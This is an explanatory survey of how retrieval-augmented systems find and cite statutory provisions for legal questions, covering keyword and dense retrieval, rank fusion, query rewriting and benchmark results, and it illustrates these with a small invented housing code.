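# Retrieval-grounded legal question answering: how systems find, cite and misuse statutes

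## Statutes, questions and the retrieve-then-answer pipeline

Retrieval-grounded legal question answering answers questions about the law in two stages. A search program first finds statutory provisions that seem relevant to the question. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, then writes an answer that cites them. A *provision* is a numbered unit of a statute or regulation, usually an article or a section, that a lawyer can cite on its own. Lawyers increasingly use such models for research. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, cite a Thomson Reuters survey in which the use of generative AI tools in legal practice rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025.

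The citations are meant to let readers check an answer against the cited articles. But the search may miss the governing provision, or the model may misread it. The legislature may also have changed the provision since, or made it depend on another. Whoever checks the answer may overlook any of these errors.

### How a code is organised

Much statute law comes in codes, which arrange their rules under nested headings. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) describes how the German Civil Code arranges about 2,400 sections under books, divisions, titles and subtitles. Sections contain subsections, which contain sentences. Belgian codes are divided into books, titles, chapters and sections, but a Belgian section is only a heading. Belgian lawyers cite articles, which contain paragraphs.

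A rule's meaning depends partly on its place in this structure. Subsection 1 of section 122 of the German code requires a person who cancels a declaration of intent to compensate the other party for relying on it, but subsection 2 removes that duty if the injured party knew, or should have known, of the ground for cancelling. Smaller fragments can lose their meaning altogether when read alone. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (De Martim, 2026) gives the example of a sub-item in Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution that consists of little more than the words "religious entities and temples of any cult". The rule that public authorities may not tax them comes only from the article's opening clause and the item above.

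Provisions in different parts of the code also depend on each other through cross-references. Some are explicit, such as section 437 of the German code, which sets out a buyer's remedies for defective goods by listing the numbers of other sections. Others are implicit, as when a section uses the word "consumer" and relies on the definition in section 13 without citing it. A provision may also refer to a different statute.

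Legislatures change existing law through amending acts. These typically state only the new wording, so to get the text as it stood on a past date, one has to apply the amendments in order. A rule can also enter into force on one date and apply from another. Small changes of wording can decide a case. Section 574b of the German code lets a tenant object to the termination of a lease. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing and signed by hand, but since 1 January 2025 "text form", such as an email, has been enough.

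### A layperson's question

People without legal training rarely ask questions in the statute's words. *STARD* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,543 questions based on real legal consultations in China and gives the example of someone bitten by another person's pet. The Chinese Civil Code covers this under damage caused by "domestic animals", so a search for "pet" and "bite" may miss the relevant provision. Such questions also leave out facts and conditions that the answer depends on, as *LegalMALR* (2026) notes of Chinese consultation data.

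In *Finding the Law*, Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis (2023) asked several legal experts who did not know Belgian law to find the articles that answer ordinary questions. The experts first decided between public and private law, then narrowed the field, chose a code and worked down its table of contents, going back up a level whenever they reached a dead end. Most search programs instead compare the question directly with the text of the provisions.

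The example question, "How can I end my student lease?", comes from LLeQA, a Belgian collection of legal questions with expert answers. The Housing Code below is invented and far shorter than any real one.

| Article | Text (invented) | Needed for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | At the end of the lease the lessor returns the deposit within one month. | no |
| 12 | A lessee enrolled in higher education may terminate the tenancy at any time on two months' notice, given in accordance with Article 31. | yes |
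| 14 | The lessor of a student lease attaches an inventory of the furniture. | no |
| 20 | The lessee of a family dwelling may terminate the tenancy on three months' notice. | no |
| 31 | A lessee gives notice of termination by letter or email. The notice period begins on the first day of the month after the lessor receives the notice. | yes |

Suppose also that the legislature amended Article 31 with effect from 1 January 2025, and that a lessee previously had to send a registered letter.

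Articles 12 and 31 are the *gold provisions*, the ones legal experts mark as the right basis for the answer. Neither shares a word with the question, while Articles 9 and 14, which are useless to the student, share two each. *Legal-DC* (2026) describes the same problem in a real system, where a search matched texts about a "purchase" and missed the provision that ties ownership to a duty to register under one's real name.

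Choosing gold provisions takes judgement, and experts differ. Two annotators worked on each question for STARD, and the team kept only the questions for which both chose the same articles. Their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The remaining questions have 1.76 gold articles on average. *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026) avoids new annotation by using the articles cited in the official solutions to Greek bar examination questions. It ignores paragraph numbers, so a system gets full credit for finding the right article even when only one paragraph of it matters.

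### From corpus to cited answer

The first step is to split the *corpus*, the collection of legal texts, into *chunks*, the pieces that the system indexes and retrieves. A chunk may be a section, a subsection, a sentence or a fixed-length window. Section 535 of the German code, on the duties of landlord and tenant, has two subsections and four sentences, and splitting at those boundaries keeps every statement whole. A fixed-length window may cut off the statement of the landlord's duty to keep the property in good condition partway through. Overlap between neighbouring windows only partly solves this problem.

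Next the system builds an index. The index stores the words of each chunk, for ranking by a formula such as BM25, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a trained model computes to represent the chunk's meaning. Many systems store both. For *GPBam*, a benchmark of German public-law examination cases, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) indexed 113,362 provisions of federal and Bavarian law and added the name of the law and the number of the provision to the text of each chunk.

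When a question arrives, the *retriever* ranks the chunks by their estimated relevance to it. The system may reword the question first. In the GPBam experiments, a separate language model turned each case into three to five legal concepts or questions. The share of gold provisions ranked in the top 50 was three times as high when searching with these as with the raw text of the case.

The system then copies the first *k* results into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. Often *k* is small. The pipeline for Indian law in *Domain-Partitioned Hybrid RAG for Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses five results by default and instructs the model to "Base your answer strictly on the provided legal documents". Zubaer and colleagues used ten by default and labelled each provision with its citation, so that the model could cite the law rather than a position in a list. They also warned the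 model in the prompt that the selection was incomplete and partly irrelevant, and that a provision missing from it might still apply.

Finally, the language model writes the answer. A good answer for the student would be: "You can leave at any time on two months' notice (Article 12). Send the notice by letter or email; the two months start on the first day of the month after your landlord receives it (Article 31)." Each statement that someone could check separately is a *claim*.

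### Scoring a ranking

Suppose the retriever ranks the five articles as follows.

| Rank | Article | Gold | Recall at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | no | 0/2 = 0 |
| 2 | 12 | yes | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 9 | no | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 4 | 20 | no | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 5 | 31 | yes | 2/2 = 1 |

*Recall at k* is the number of gold provisions among the first k results, divided by the number of all gold provisions for the question. With k = 3 the prompt contains Articles 14, 12 and 9, and recall is one half. The model never sees how to give notice or when the period begins. (Recall at 5 is perfect only because the invented code has five articles.)

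*Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the rank of the first gold provision, which here is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if Article 31 were at rank 3, or at rank 3,000 of a larger code, because the measure ignores gold provisions after the first. Louis and colleagues left it out of *Finding the Law* for this reason, since some of their questions have up to 100 relevant articles. Both scores are usually averaged over many questions, and the average reciprocal rank is called mean reciprocal rank.

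Retrieval scores can be low on real legal codes. In *Chunking German Legal Code*, Prior and colleagues ran 525 lay questions, with about 1.7 gold sections each, against the whole German Civil Code. The best method split the code into subsections and had a recall at 10 of 0.47, so it missed more than half of the gold sections on average. Splitting by section gave 0.46, which was not a statistically significant difference. Fixed-length windows and chunks whose boundaries a language model had chosen did worst. Recall is lower still on GPBam, a harder task whose reference solutions cite 52 different provisions on average. Ten results could cover only about a fifth of those, and the best recall at 50 that Zubaer and colleagues got from an ordinary search was 24%.

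### Reading, generating and answering from memory

The design has several names. *Retrieving and Reading* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) traces the "Retriever-Reader" architecture to systems that borrowed their second component from machine reading comprehension, which is answering a question about a given passage. *A Survey for Efficient Open Domain Question Answering* (2022) divides these readers into extractive ones, which copy a span of the retrieved text, and generative ones, which compose the answer. Some writers reserve "reader" for extraction. *Generator-Retriever-Generator Approach for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2023), for example, lists "Retriever-Reader" and "Retriever-Generator" as separate approaches. Legal researchers are less strict, and *Interpretable Long-Form Legal Question Answering with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis, 2023)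 calls its pipeline "retrieve-then-read" and the second component a "generator". For systems that compose their answers, "retrieve-then-read" and "retrieve-then-generate" mean the same thing, and the *reader* is the language model that writes from the question and the retrieved provisions. The most common name for the whole design is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020).

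A language model can also answer without searching, using what it retained from its training text. That memory stops at some date and is imprecise about numbers. *Legal-R1* (2026) gives two examples from Chinese law. Without retrieval, a model asked for Article 14 of the consumer protection law produced an older version that lacked the clause on personal information. Asked for Article 36 of the law on sole proprietorships, it produced the text of Article 32. With retrieval, the operator can replace the index when the law changes without changing the model.

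How much retrieval improves the answers depends heavily on the question. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior and colleagues had a language model generate questions that turn on amendments made after November 2024, including section 574b, and kept the 115 that legal experts accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model trained before that date, reached a fully correct outcome on 24% of them from memory and on 87% with provisions filtered by date. Its legal reasoning from memory never earned full marks. The benefit was much smaller in GPBam. Across seven models, retrieved provisions added at most 4.1 points out of 100 to the score of a legal opinion, and three models showed no significant gain. Even supplying the provisions cited in the reference solution raised scores by only 2 to 6 points. Over 32 models, the quality of the opinions correlated strongly, at 0.92, with the ability to recite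 statutes word for word from memory.

These results are compatible because Prior and colleagues chose questions on which the current wording of the law decides the outcome, whereas an examination case also requires spotting the issues and arguing from the facts. The GPBam correlation does not show that reciting statutes makes a model better at law, since stronger models may do both better. The instructions with and without retrieval also differed somewhat. Still, the text of the law alone is unlikely to make a weak model good at legal work.

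### How a citation fails

The crudest failure is a citation to a provision that does not exist. If the answer cites a nonexistent Article 47, the student can quickly find the error by checking the Housing Code. Lawyers have got into trouble with courts since 2023 for citing invented sources of this kind. De Martim argues that, because of retrieval, the typical error is now to cite a real document that is out of date or incomplete. His paper is a theoretical survey and does not measure how often these errors occur.

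An answer may also cite a real provision that says something else. For example, a student who is told "You must give two months' notice (Article 14)" may find that Article 14 is about furniture. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark on Canadian case law, includes an error that is harder to spot. A retrieved document stated that solicitor-client privilege prevents a certain disclosure, and the answer cited it for the opposite. Both citations lack *support*, the relation that holds when the cited text, read alone, entails the claim.

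A cited text can support a claim without governing the case. "Send a registered letter (Article 31)" is fully supported by the version that applied until the end of 2024, but it is wrong for a student who gives notice today. It would be right for a notice sent in November 2024, so a checker needs the date of the facts as well as the text. "You must give three months' notice (Article 20)" cites a rule that is in force but covers family dwellings. Researchers call a claim *misgrounded* when it cites a real source that does not support it or does not apply. Studies differ on whether such claims count as *hallucination*, the broader word for a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, which makes their rates hard to compare.

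Other citations are correct but incomplete without a second provision. Suppose the student reads, "If your landlord gets your email on 10 March, the lease ends on 10 May (Article 12)." Article 12 does give two months, but under Article 31 the period begins on 1 April, so the lease runs until 31 May. With the ranking above and k = 3, the reader could not have worked out the correct date from the prompt, though it could have inferred from the words "in accordance with Article 31" that something was missing.

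Finally, a citation can be right in all these respects even though the model did not use the cited text. The model may have produced "two months" from memory and attached Article 12 because it was the closest match in the prompt. In that case *reliance* is absent, because the claim did not depend on the cited text. Comparing the answer with the article won't reveal this. One way to check is to change "two months" to "four months" in the retrieved text and ask again. If the answer is still two months, the model is not relying on Article 12, and it may well keep giving the old period after the legislature changes it.

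## Finding provisions by keyword and by embedding, from 2014

COLIEE, the Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment, is a yearly contest in which research teams test their systems on the same legal questions. It began in 2014, according to *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026). Two of its tasks use the Japanese Civil Code, and their results over the years show how statute search moved from matching words to comparing vectors.

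### COLIEE and the Japanese Civil Code

Each question is a statement from the Japanese bar examination that is either right or wrong in law. In the retrieval task, a system returns the articles needed to decide whether the statement is right. In the entailment task, it answers yes or no. Yoshioka's *COLIEE2023 summary* reports nine teams in that year's statute law tasks.

An article is gold if it settles whether the statement is true. Gain, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2021) explain in *IITP@COLIEE 2019* that if three articles settle a statement only in combination, all three are gold, and if two articles each settle it alone, both are gold.

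The statements mostly use the language of the code. One example in *Towards an In-Depth Comprehension of Case Relevance for Better Legal Retrieval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concerns the transfer of a revolving mortgage before the principal is fixed, which requires the mortgagor's approval. Its gold articles, 398-12 and 398-13, also contain the words "revolving mortgage", "principal", "mortgagor" and "approval". A layperson would be unlikely to use these terms when asking about such a transfer.

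The retrieval score is F2, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of returned articles that are gold:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The formula gives recall more weight than precision. A system that returns the one gold article and one irrelevant article has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F2 of 0.83. A system that returns only one of two gold articles has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F2 of 0.56. The organisers average the score over all questions.

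In 2019 Gain and colleagues used BM25, a keyword formula, to rank the articles in an English translation of the code, and returned the top article for each of 98 questions. According to their text, 54 of these articles were among the 121 gold ones, for an F2 of 0.46, though their results table gives 0.41. When they returned 100 articles per question, the lists contained 109 of the 121. BM25 therefore ranked most gold articles in the top tenth, but often ranked a wrong article first. Their system for the yes/no task was right 59% of the time.

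By 2025 the best F2 was 0.84, from the team JNLP, followed by the team CAPTAIN at 0.83. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the systems both teams built the year before. Each team trained several copies of BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, to rank the articles, then used larger language models to filter the list. The team KIS won the yes/no task with 66 correct answers (90%). It showed a Japanese language model a few solved examples before each question.

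The 2026 edition combined search and answering, so systems had to return a yes or no together with the supporting articles. The rules allowed only open models released before 15 July 2025, so that no model could have seen the examination during training. The team NOWJ won with 78 correct answers out of 82. Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026) describe its system in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*. An embedding model first selected 20 articles, and a second step reordered them using a language model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input. A large language model then answered, with similar solved questions in its prompt. Ngo and colleagues credit the reordering because their two runs without it had only 73 correct answers, but those runs also used a different language model, which may explain the gain.

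NOWJ found every gold article, but its F2 was only 0.22. A system that returned all 20 articles when one of them was gold would score about the same (0.25 / 1.2 = 0.21). JNLP also found every gold article, with an F2 of 0.78, but had four fewer correct answers. NOWJ's winning system was therefore very good at answering and poor at citing. A reader checking one of its answers would have had to search some twenty articles for the one that mattered.

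Alshehri and colleagues entered the same task with keyword search. Japanese has no spaces between words, so they split the text into overlapping pairs of characters and ranked articles by the pairs they share with the statement. They took the ten best articles and added any articles those ten cite by number. This found 94–98% of the gold articles, but their best official run had only 65 correct answers. After the contest, when the correct answers were public, they gave the same articles to a stronger language model.

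| System, COLIEE 2026 | Source of the articles | Correct out of 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Alshehri and colleagues, official run | keywords and cross-references | 65 |
| Alshehri and colleagues, stronger model | keywords and cross-references | 75 |
| Ngo and colleagues | embeddings, reordered | 78 |
| Best system in the separate yes/no task | gold articles supplied by the organisers | 79 |

On this small code of 725 articles, keyword search with a good reader came within three questions of the winner, and the winner came within one question of the best system that was given the gold articles from the start. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which describes an open model for Japanese law, reports a similar result on 511 older COLIEE statements. The model was right on 64.8% from memory, 79.5% with retrieved articles and 80.6% with the gold articles, so better search could have added only about one point. On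 a test of specialised Japanese statutes, the three figures were 58.0%, 77.0% and 93.6%, so imperfect retrieval lowered accuracy by almost 17 points. Success on the Civil Code is therefore a poor guide to how well search will work in less familiar law.

### How BM25 scores an article

Ranking by shared words is called *sparse retrieval*, because a text contains only a tiny part of the vocabulary and a list of its word counts is nearly all zeros. BM25, the standard method, adds up a contribution from every word q of the question Q that occurs in the article D:

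score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [ f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl) ]

Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the article, |D| is the article's length in words, and avgdl is the average length in the corpus. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. A common version for a corpus of N articles, n of which contain the word, is

IDF(q) = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

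The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls how strongly the formula penalises long articles. With b = 0, length has no effect.

This example uses the question "How can I end my student lease?" and the five invented articles of the Housing Code, which average 18 words. Only Articles 9 and 14 share words with the question. "End" occurs only in Article 9 and "student" only in Article 14, so both words have an IDF of ln 4 = 1.386. "Lease" occurs in both articles, so its IDF is ln 2.4 = 0.875. The parameters are k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

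| | Article 9 (deposit) | Article 14 (furniture) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | end, lease | student, lease |
| Length in words | 14 | 12 |
| Length factor, 0.25 + 0.75 × length / 18 | 0.833 | 0.75 |
| Multiplier, 2.2 / (1 + 1.2 × length factor) | 1.100 | 1.158 |
| Score, multiplier × (1.386 + 0.875) | 2.49 | 2.62 |

Article 14 comes first because it is slightly shorter. Articles 12 and 31, the gold provisions, score zero, and no choice of k₁ and b can change that. This is the vocabulary gap, the main weakness of keyword search over statutes. But keyword search needs no training examples, very little computation and only a small index, and it can match a defined term or an article number exactly.

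### Comparing vectors

*Dense retrieval* ranks provisions by how close their learned vectors are to the question's vector. The usual design, the *bi-encoder*, computes one vector for the question and one for each provision. The system can compute the provisions' vectors in advance, so when a question arrives it only has to encode the question and compare its vector with theirs.

Louis and colleagues built a retriever of this kind for LLeQA, their Belgian collection of 1,868 questions and 27,942 articles. It uses CamemBERT, a French-language variant of BERT, which outputs a vector for every *token*, a word or piece of a word. A pooling step combines these into a single vector, for instance by averaging them. The same encoder processes questions and articles, so their vectors are in the same space. The similarity of two vectors is usually measured by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the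 same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

An encoder fresh from general training has no particular reason to place "end my student lease" near "a lessee enrolled in higher education may terminate the tenancy". Louis and colleagues therefore trained it on pairs of a question q and a gold provision p⁺, together with a set of irrelevant provisions, the *negatives*. The training minimises a contrastive loss:

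loss = −log [ exp(s(q, p⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(s(q, p) / τ) ]

The function s measures similarity, and the sum runs over the gold provision and all the negatives. The fraction acts as the probability of picking the gold provision from this group. The loss is small when the gold provision is closer to the question than every negative is.

The *temperature* τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Louis and colleagues used 0.01. Suppose Article 12, the gold provision, has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and Article 14 has 0.75. Dividing the gap of 0.05 by 0.01 gives 5, and e⁵ is about 148, so the odds in favour of Article 12 are 148 to 1. With a temperature of 1, they would be only 1.05 to 1. At 0.01, swapping the two similarities raises the loss from 0.007 to about 5. Training therefore concentrates on negatives whose similarity to the question is still close to or above that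 of the gold provision.

A low temperature also matters because cosines are bounded between −1 and 1. If there are 31 negatives and each scores 0.05 below the gold provision, the gold provision has a probability of 83% at τ = 0.01 and 3% at τ = 1. Even the largest possible gap would raise that to only 19% at τ = 1, so the loss could never become small.

The negatives came from two places. Training processed 32 question-provision pairs at a time, and for each question the provisions from the other pairs served as *in-batch negatives*. These need no extra encoding, but most are too easy to rule out, such as an article on funeral costs when the question is about a student lease. The team therefore added *hard negatives*, the top BM25 results that are not gold. For the student's question these would be Articles 14 and 9. Training the encoder to place them further from the question makes it rely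 on more than the shared words "student lease".

Training on about 1,500 legal questions took 1.7 hours on one graphics processor. On the LLeQA development set, the questions set aside for tuning and comparing systems, the trained model's recall at 5 was 48.6%. This was nearly three times the recall of BM25 (17.4%) and of the large version of mE5 (16.5%), a multilingual embedding model without legal training. More than half of the gold articles were still missing from the top five, which Louis and colleagues call a major bottleneck for the language model that writes the answers.

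### Adding the hierarchy of the code

LLeQA builds on BSARD, a collection of 1,108 Belgian legal questions and 22,633 statutory articles that Louis and Spanakis published in 2022. On BSARD, bi-encoders trained on the questions clearly beat keyword weighting. But these models encoded each article on its own, without the headings above it.

The graph retriever in *Finding the Law* (2023) uses these headings. It represents the legislation as a graph in which every article and every heading is a node, with links between each heading and whatever stands directly beneath it. A bi-encoder first gives each node a vector. A *graph neural network* then updates the vector of each node v by mixing in the vectors of its neighbours u. In a general form,

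new h(v) = σ( W₁ h(v) + Σ a(u, v) W₂ h(u) )

where h is a node's vector, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, a(u, v) is the weight of a neighbour and σ is a simple nonlinear function. One update brings the heading into the article's vector. A second update also brings in whatever the heading took from its other neighbours, such as the chapter above it and the articles next door.

Suppose Article 12 of the Housing Code is under the heading "Student leases" but its text contains neither word. After one update, its vector includes some of the heading's meaning and moves closer to the student's question. The vector for the furniture rule in Article 14 would also move closer if that article were under the same heading. The hierarchy therefore helps a search reach the right chapter, but the search still needs the text of the articles to choose between them.

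A system can also put an article's headings in front of its text before encoding it. For LLeQA, Louis and colleagues stored these headings as a full path, from the name of the statute down to the subsection. A generative model by Qin and colleagues (2024) learns an identifier for each legal document that reflects a hierarchy of meanings. Given a question, it outputs the identifiers that fit instead of comparing vectors.

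### Between keywords and single vectors

A single vector has to summarise a whole article, which may contain several rules. Three other designs keep more detail, at different costs.

*Learned sparse* models such as SPLADE keep a weight for each word in a vocabulary, as BM25 does, but a language model sets the weights. It can also give weight to words that do not occur in the text. Article 12 might get some weight for "student" and "lease", so an ordinary word index could find it in a search for those words.

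*Late interaction*, the method of ColBERT, stores a vector for every token of an article. For each token of the question, it finds the most similar token in the article, and it adds up these best similarities:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ · dⱼ

"End" could then match "terminate" and "student" could match "education", even if the rest of the article is about something else. The drawback is a large index.

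A *cross-encoder* takes the question and one article together and outputs a relevance score. It can relate every word of one to every word of the other, but the system can't compute any scores before the question arrives. Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis (2024), in *Know When to Fuse*, estimated that searching all 27,942 articles this way would take about two minutes per question on a graphics processor, some 9,500 times as long as single-vector search. In practice, a cross-encoder therefore only reorders a list of candidates from a faster method, a step called *reranking*.

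The same study trained all of these designs from the same French base model, once on general web-search questions only and once with the LLeQA training questions added. The table gives recall at 10 on the 195 questions of the LLeQA test set.

| Method | General training only | With LLeQA training | Index size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.7% | (no training) | 6.6 MB |
| SPLADE | 10.7% | 43.4% | 30.2 MB |
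| Single-vector bi-encoder | 14.6% | 55.8% | 81.9 MB |
| ColBERT | 14.8% | 43.2% | 185.8 MB |
| Cross-encoder, reordering 1,000 candidates | 29.0% | 47.3% | none |

Every neural method did worse than BM25 with general training only, but better once 1,472 legal questions were added to the training. The simplest dense design then did best. The cross-encoder's second place is somewhat surprising because it had been the most accurate on general web questions. Its score is not strictly comparable, because it worked on a list of candidates while the other methods searched the whole corpus.

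### When combining rankings helps

Keyword and dense retrieval make different mistakes, so it seems natural to combine them. *Reciprocal rank fusion* combines their rankings using only each article's position. An article gets 1 / (k + rank) points from each ranking, usually with k = 60, and the points are added up. Ignoring the original scores is convenient because a BM25 score of 2.62 and a cosine of 0.80 have no common scale.

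The method works badly if one of the rankings is bad. Suppose a dense retriever ranks the Housing Code's provisions perfectly, as 12, 31, 14, 20, 9, but BM25 returns only 14 and 9.

| Article | Points from dense ranking | Points from BM25 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1/63 | 1/61 | 0.0323 |
| 9 | 1/65 | 1/62 | 0.0315 |
| 12 (gold) | 1/61 | 0 | 0.0164 |
| 31 (gold) | 1/62 | 0 | 0.0161 |
| 20 | 1/64 | 0 | 0.0156 |

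Fusion moves the two useless articles to the top, and recall at 2 falls from 1 to 0. This happens because, with k = 60, an article scores far higher for appearing in both lists than for ranking first in only one.

*Know When to Fuse* systematically tests this on the LLeQA development set. It covers rank fusion and methods that rescale the scores and add them, with equal or tuned weights. Without legal training, 72 of 88 combinations had a higher recall at 10 than any of the methods they combined. The best combination used all four search methods and reached 32.3%, compared with 23.2% for the best single method. With legal training, about 70% of the combinations did worse than at least one of the methods they combined. The bi-encoder alone reached 59.5%. Adding BM25 lowered this to 48.5% with rank fusion but raised it to 61.9% with tuned weights. Of the 27 combinations that still helped, 23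 used tuned weights.

Louis and colleagues conclude from this that fusion is useful for untuned models. *GreekBarRetrieval*, the benchmark of Greek bar examination questions, suggests a somewhat different rule. Its best locally run embedding model, Qwen3-8B, was not trained on the benchmark, yet fusion with BM25 lowered its recall at 100 from 67% to 64%. BM25 alone reached 36%. In the Belgian test without legal training, the four methods had all scored between 18% and 23%. Fusion seems to help when the methods are about equally good and make different errors, and to hurt when one is much weaker, whether or not they have been tuned.

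### Does dense retrieval beat sparse retrieval?

The LLeQA result of 48.6% against 17.4% looks decisive, but it depends on the training and on the choice of questions.

| Test | BM25 | Embeddings without legal tuning | Embeddings tuned on the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLeQA development set, recall at 5 | 17.4% | 16.5% (mE5 large) | 48.6% |
| LLeQA development set, recall at 10 | 23.2% | 30.6% (BGE-M3) | 59.5% |
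| LLeQA test set, recall at 10 | 36.7% | 32.5% (BGE-M3) | 55.8% |
| GreekBarRetrieval, recall at 100 | 36% | 67% (Qwen3-8B), 77% (Gemini-001) | not tested |

LLeQA's development and test sets come from the same collection and have about 200 questions each. BGE-M3, a strong multilingual embedding model, beats BM25 on the development set and loses to it on the test set. The tuned bi-encoder beats BM25 on both, but its recall is 2.6 times that of BM25 on one and only 1.5 times on the other. The sets differ in topic, with housing making up 43% of the test questions and 27% of the development questions. The test set consists of the questions for which experts had named the exact paragraph, and such questions may be easier for keyword search.

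Tuning has the largest and most consistent effect in these figures, though some of that effect may come from the collection. All LLeQA questions come from the website of one Belgian organisation. Only 8% of the articles in the corpus answer any of them, and nearly half of those articles belong to five statutes. A retriever trained on such data can learn which articles tend to be answers, as well as what the questions mean. This would help more with questions from that website than with a question about a rarely cited decree. Neither study reports recall separately for articles that never occurred in training, which would show how much of the gain comes from learning which articles tend to be answers.

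Embedding models also differ greatly. The Greek benchmark tested nine, some general-purpose and some made for legal text, and recall at 100 ranged from 8% for Nomic-v1.5, a small model trained on English, to 77% for Google's Gemini-001. Within the Qwen3 family, recall rose with model size, from 45% to 62% to 67%. Some dense retrieval systems are therefore far worse than BM25 and others far better, so an average over them would mean little.

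Corpus size matters because a larger corpus holds more articles that resemble the question. Ten results are 1.4% of the Japanese Civil Code but 0.04% of the LLeQA corpus. BM25 found 36% of the gold articles in its first 100 results on the Greek corpus, against 94–98% for the Japanese keyword system. Size can't explain this contrast, because 100 results are 1.6% of the 6,308 Greek articles, close to the Japanese share. Cross-references helped the Japanese system a little, but the wording of the questions probably matters more.

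The 283 Greek questions include the facts of a case and average 290 words, most of them about everyday events. In one example, a man with a heart condition goes to the only pharmacy open at night. The pharmacist refuses to give him his medicine because of a personal quarrel, and a third person hits the pharmacist and takes it. The question is which crimes the two committed. The gold articles are those of the Greek Penal Code on attempt, homicide, omission and the defence of others. They do not mention pharmacies or medicine, but BM25 gives a higher score to any article that does. Some facts are also irrelevant to the question, because the same case is used for several questions. Greek word endings vary a lot, but three ways of processing them made little difference, and tuning k₁ and b raised recall only from 36% to 41%.

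In the Greek example, the search can succeed only after someone recognizes that withholding medicine may be attempted homicide by omission. Matching by meaning only partly helps, because the facts of a case and the rule that governs them do not mean the same thing. Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval benchmark around this kind of legal reasoning, with one task from bar examinations and another, Housing Statute QA, on housing statutes. According to *GreekBarRetrieval*, their work also shows that supplying the relevant passages can substantially improve the answers.

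Chunk size affects the two methods differently. BM25 can use every word of a long article, while an encoder has a maximum input length, which was 384 tokens for the LLeQA bi-encoder. The median length of a gold article is 84 words, but 1,515 articles have more than 500. The encoder never processed the ends of those, so dense retrieval could not use a rule in the last paragraph. Splitting the articles would avoid this, but could separate a rule from its conditions. Louis and colleagues did not vary the cut-off, so its effect is unclear. On the German Civil Code, splitting by subsection instead of by section changed recall at 10 by only one point, so chunk size probably matters less than tuning and wording.

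*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) found almost no difference between keyword and embedding search. Nine language models answered 37.1% of questions correctly with BM25, a keyword method, and 36.9% with a small embedding model. But the result is weak evidence about which method finds statutes better, because the models did slightly better without any retrieved text, at 38.5%, and the searches had no governing provision to find. The questions concerned contracts, American case holdings and human rights judgments, and the searches returned similar passages from each benchmark's training data.

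### Rewriting the question

A system can also rewrite the question without changing the retriever. Suppose a language model turns "How can I end my student lease?" into the keywords "lessee, higher education, terminate, tenancy, notice" to search the Housing Code. With the same formula and constants as before, BM25 now scores Article 12 at 5.03, Article 20 at 3.11 and Article 31 at 1.21. Articles 9 and 14 drop to zero. The two gold provisions, Articles 12 and 31, rank first and third, with the rule on family dwellings, Article 20, between them.

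The Greek benchmark tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model wrote a list of legal keywords for BM25 and a short statement in legal language for the embedding models, leaving out irrelevant facts in both cases. Recall at 100 rose from 36% to 60% for BM25 and from 67% to 73% for Qwen3-8B. Translating everything into English added only two and four points, respectively. Adding frequent terms from the first results to the query, an older technique called pseudo-relevance feedback, changed almost nothing.

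BM25 gained four times as much, which fits the idea that its main problem was vocabulary. Rewriting also tripled recall at 50 on German examination cases, which supports the same idea. But the language model now has to bridge the vocabulary gap, so it must recognise the legal issue before it sees any provision. If it mistakes the pharmacist's refusal for a breach of contract, it will write keywords for contract law, and even a perfect retriever will return the wrong part of the law.

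A more elaborate version repeats the search. In each round, a language model writes a keyword query, BM25 returns 100 articles, and the model keeps those that seem useful. It then writes a new query from a different legal angle. The articles that the model kept in the most rounds rank first.

| Method, GreekBarRetrieval | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 16% | 36% | 0.4 seconds |
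| BM25, question rewritten once | 30% | 60% | not given |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 67% | 1.2 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B, question rewritten once | 44% | 73% | 5 seconds |
| BM25, ten rounds | 52% | 67% | 27 minutes |

After ten rounds, BM25 had the best recall at 10 of any method tested, ahead of Gemini-001 at 48%, which is useful when only ten articles go into the prompt. The loop did less well further down the list because the model discarded gold articles that BM25 had found. After one round, recall at 100 was 45%, lower than with a single plain rewrite and no selection.

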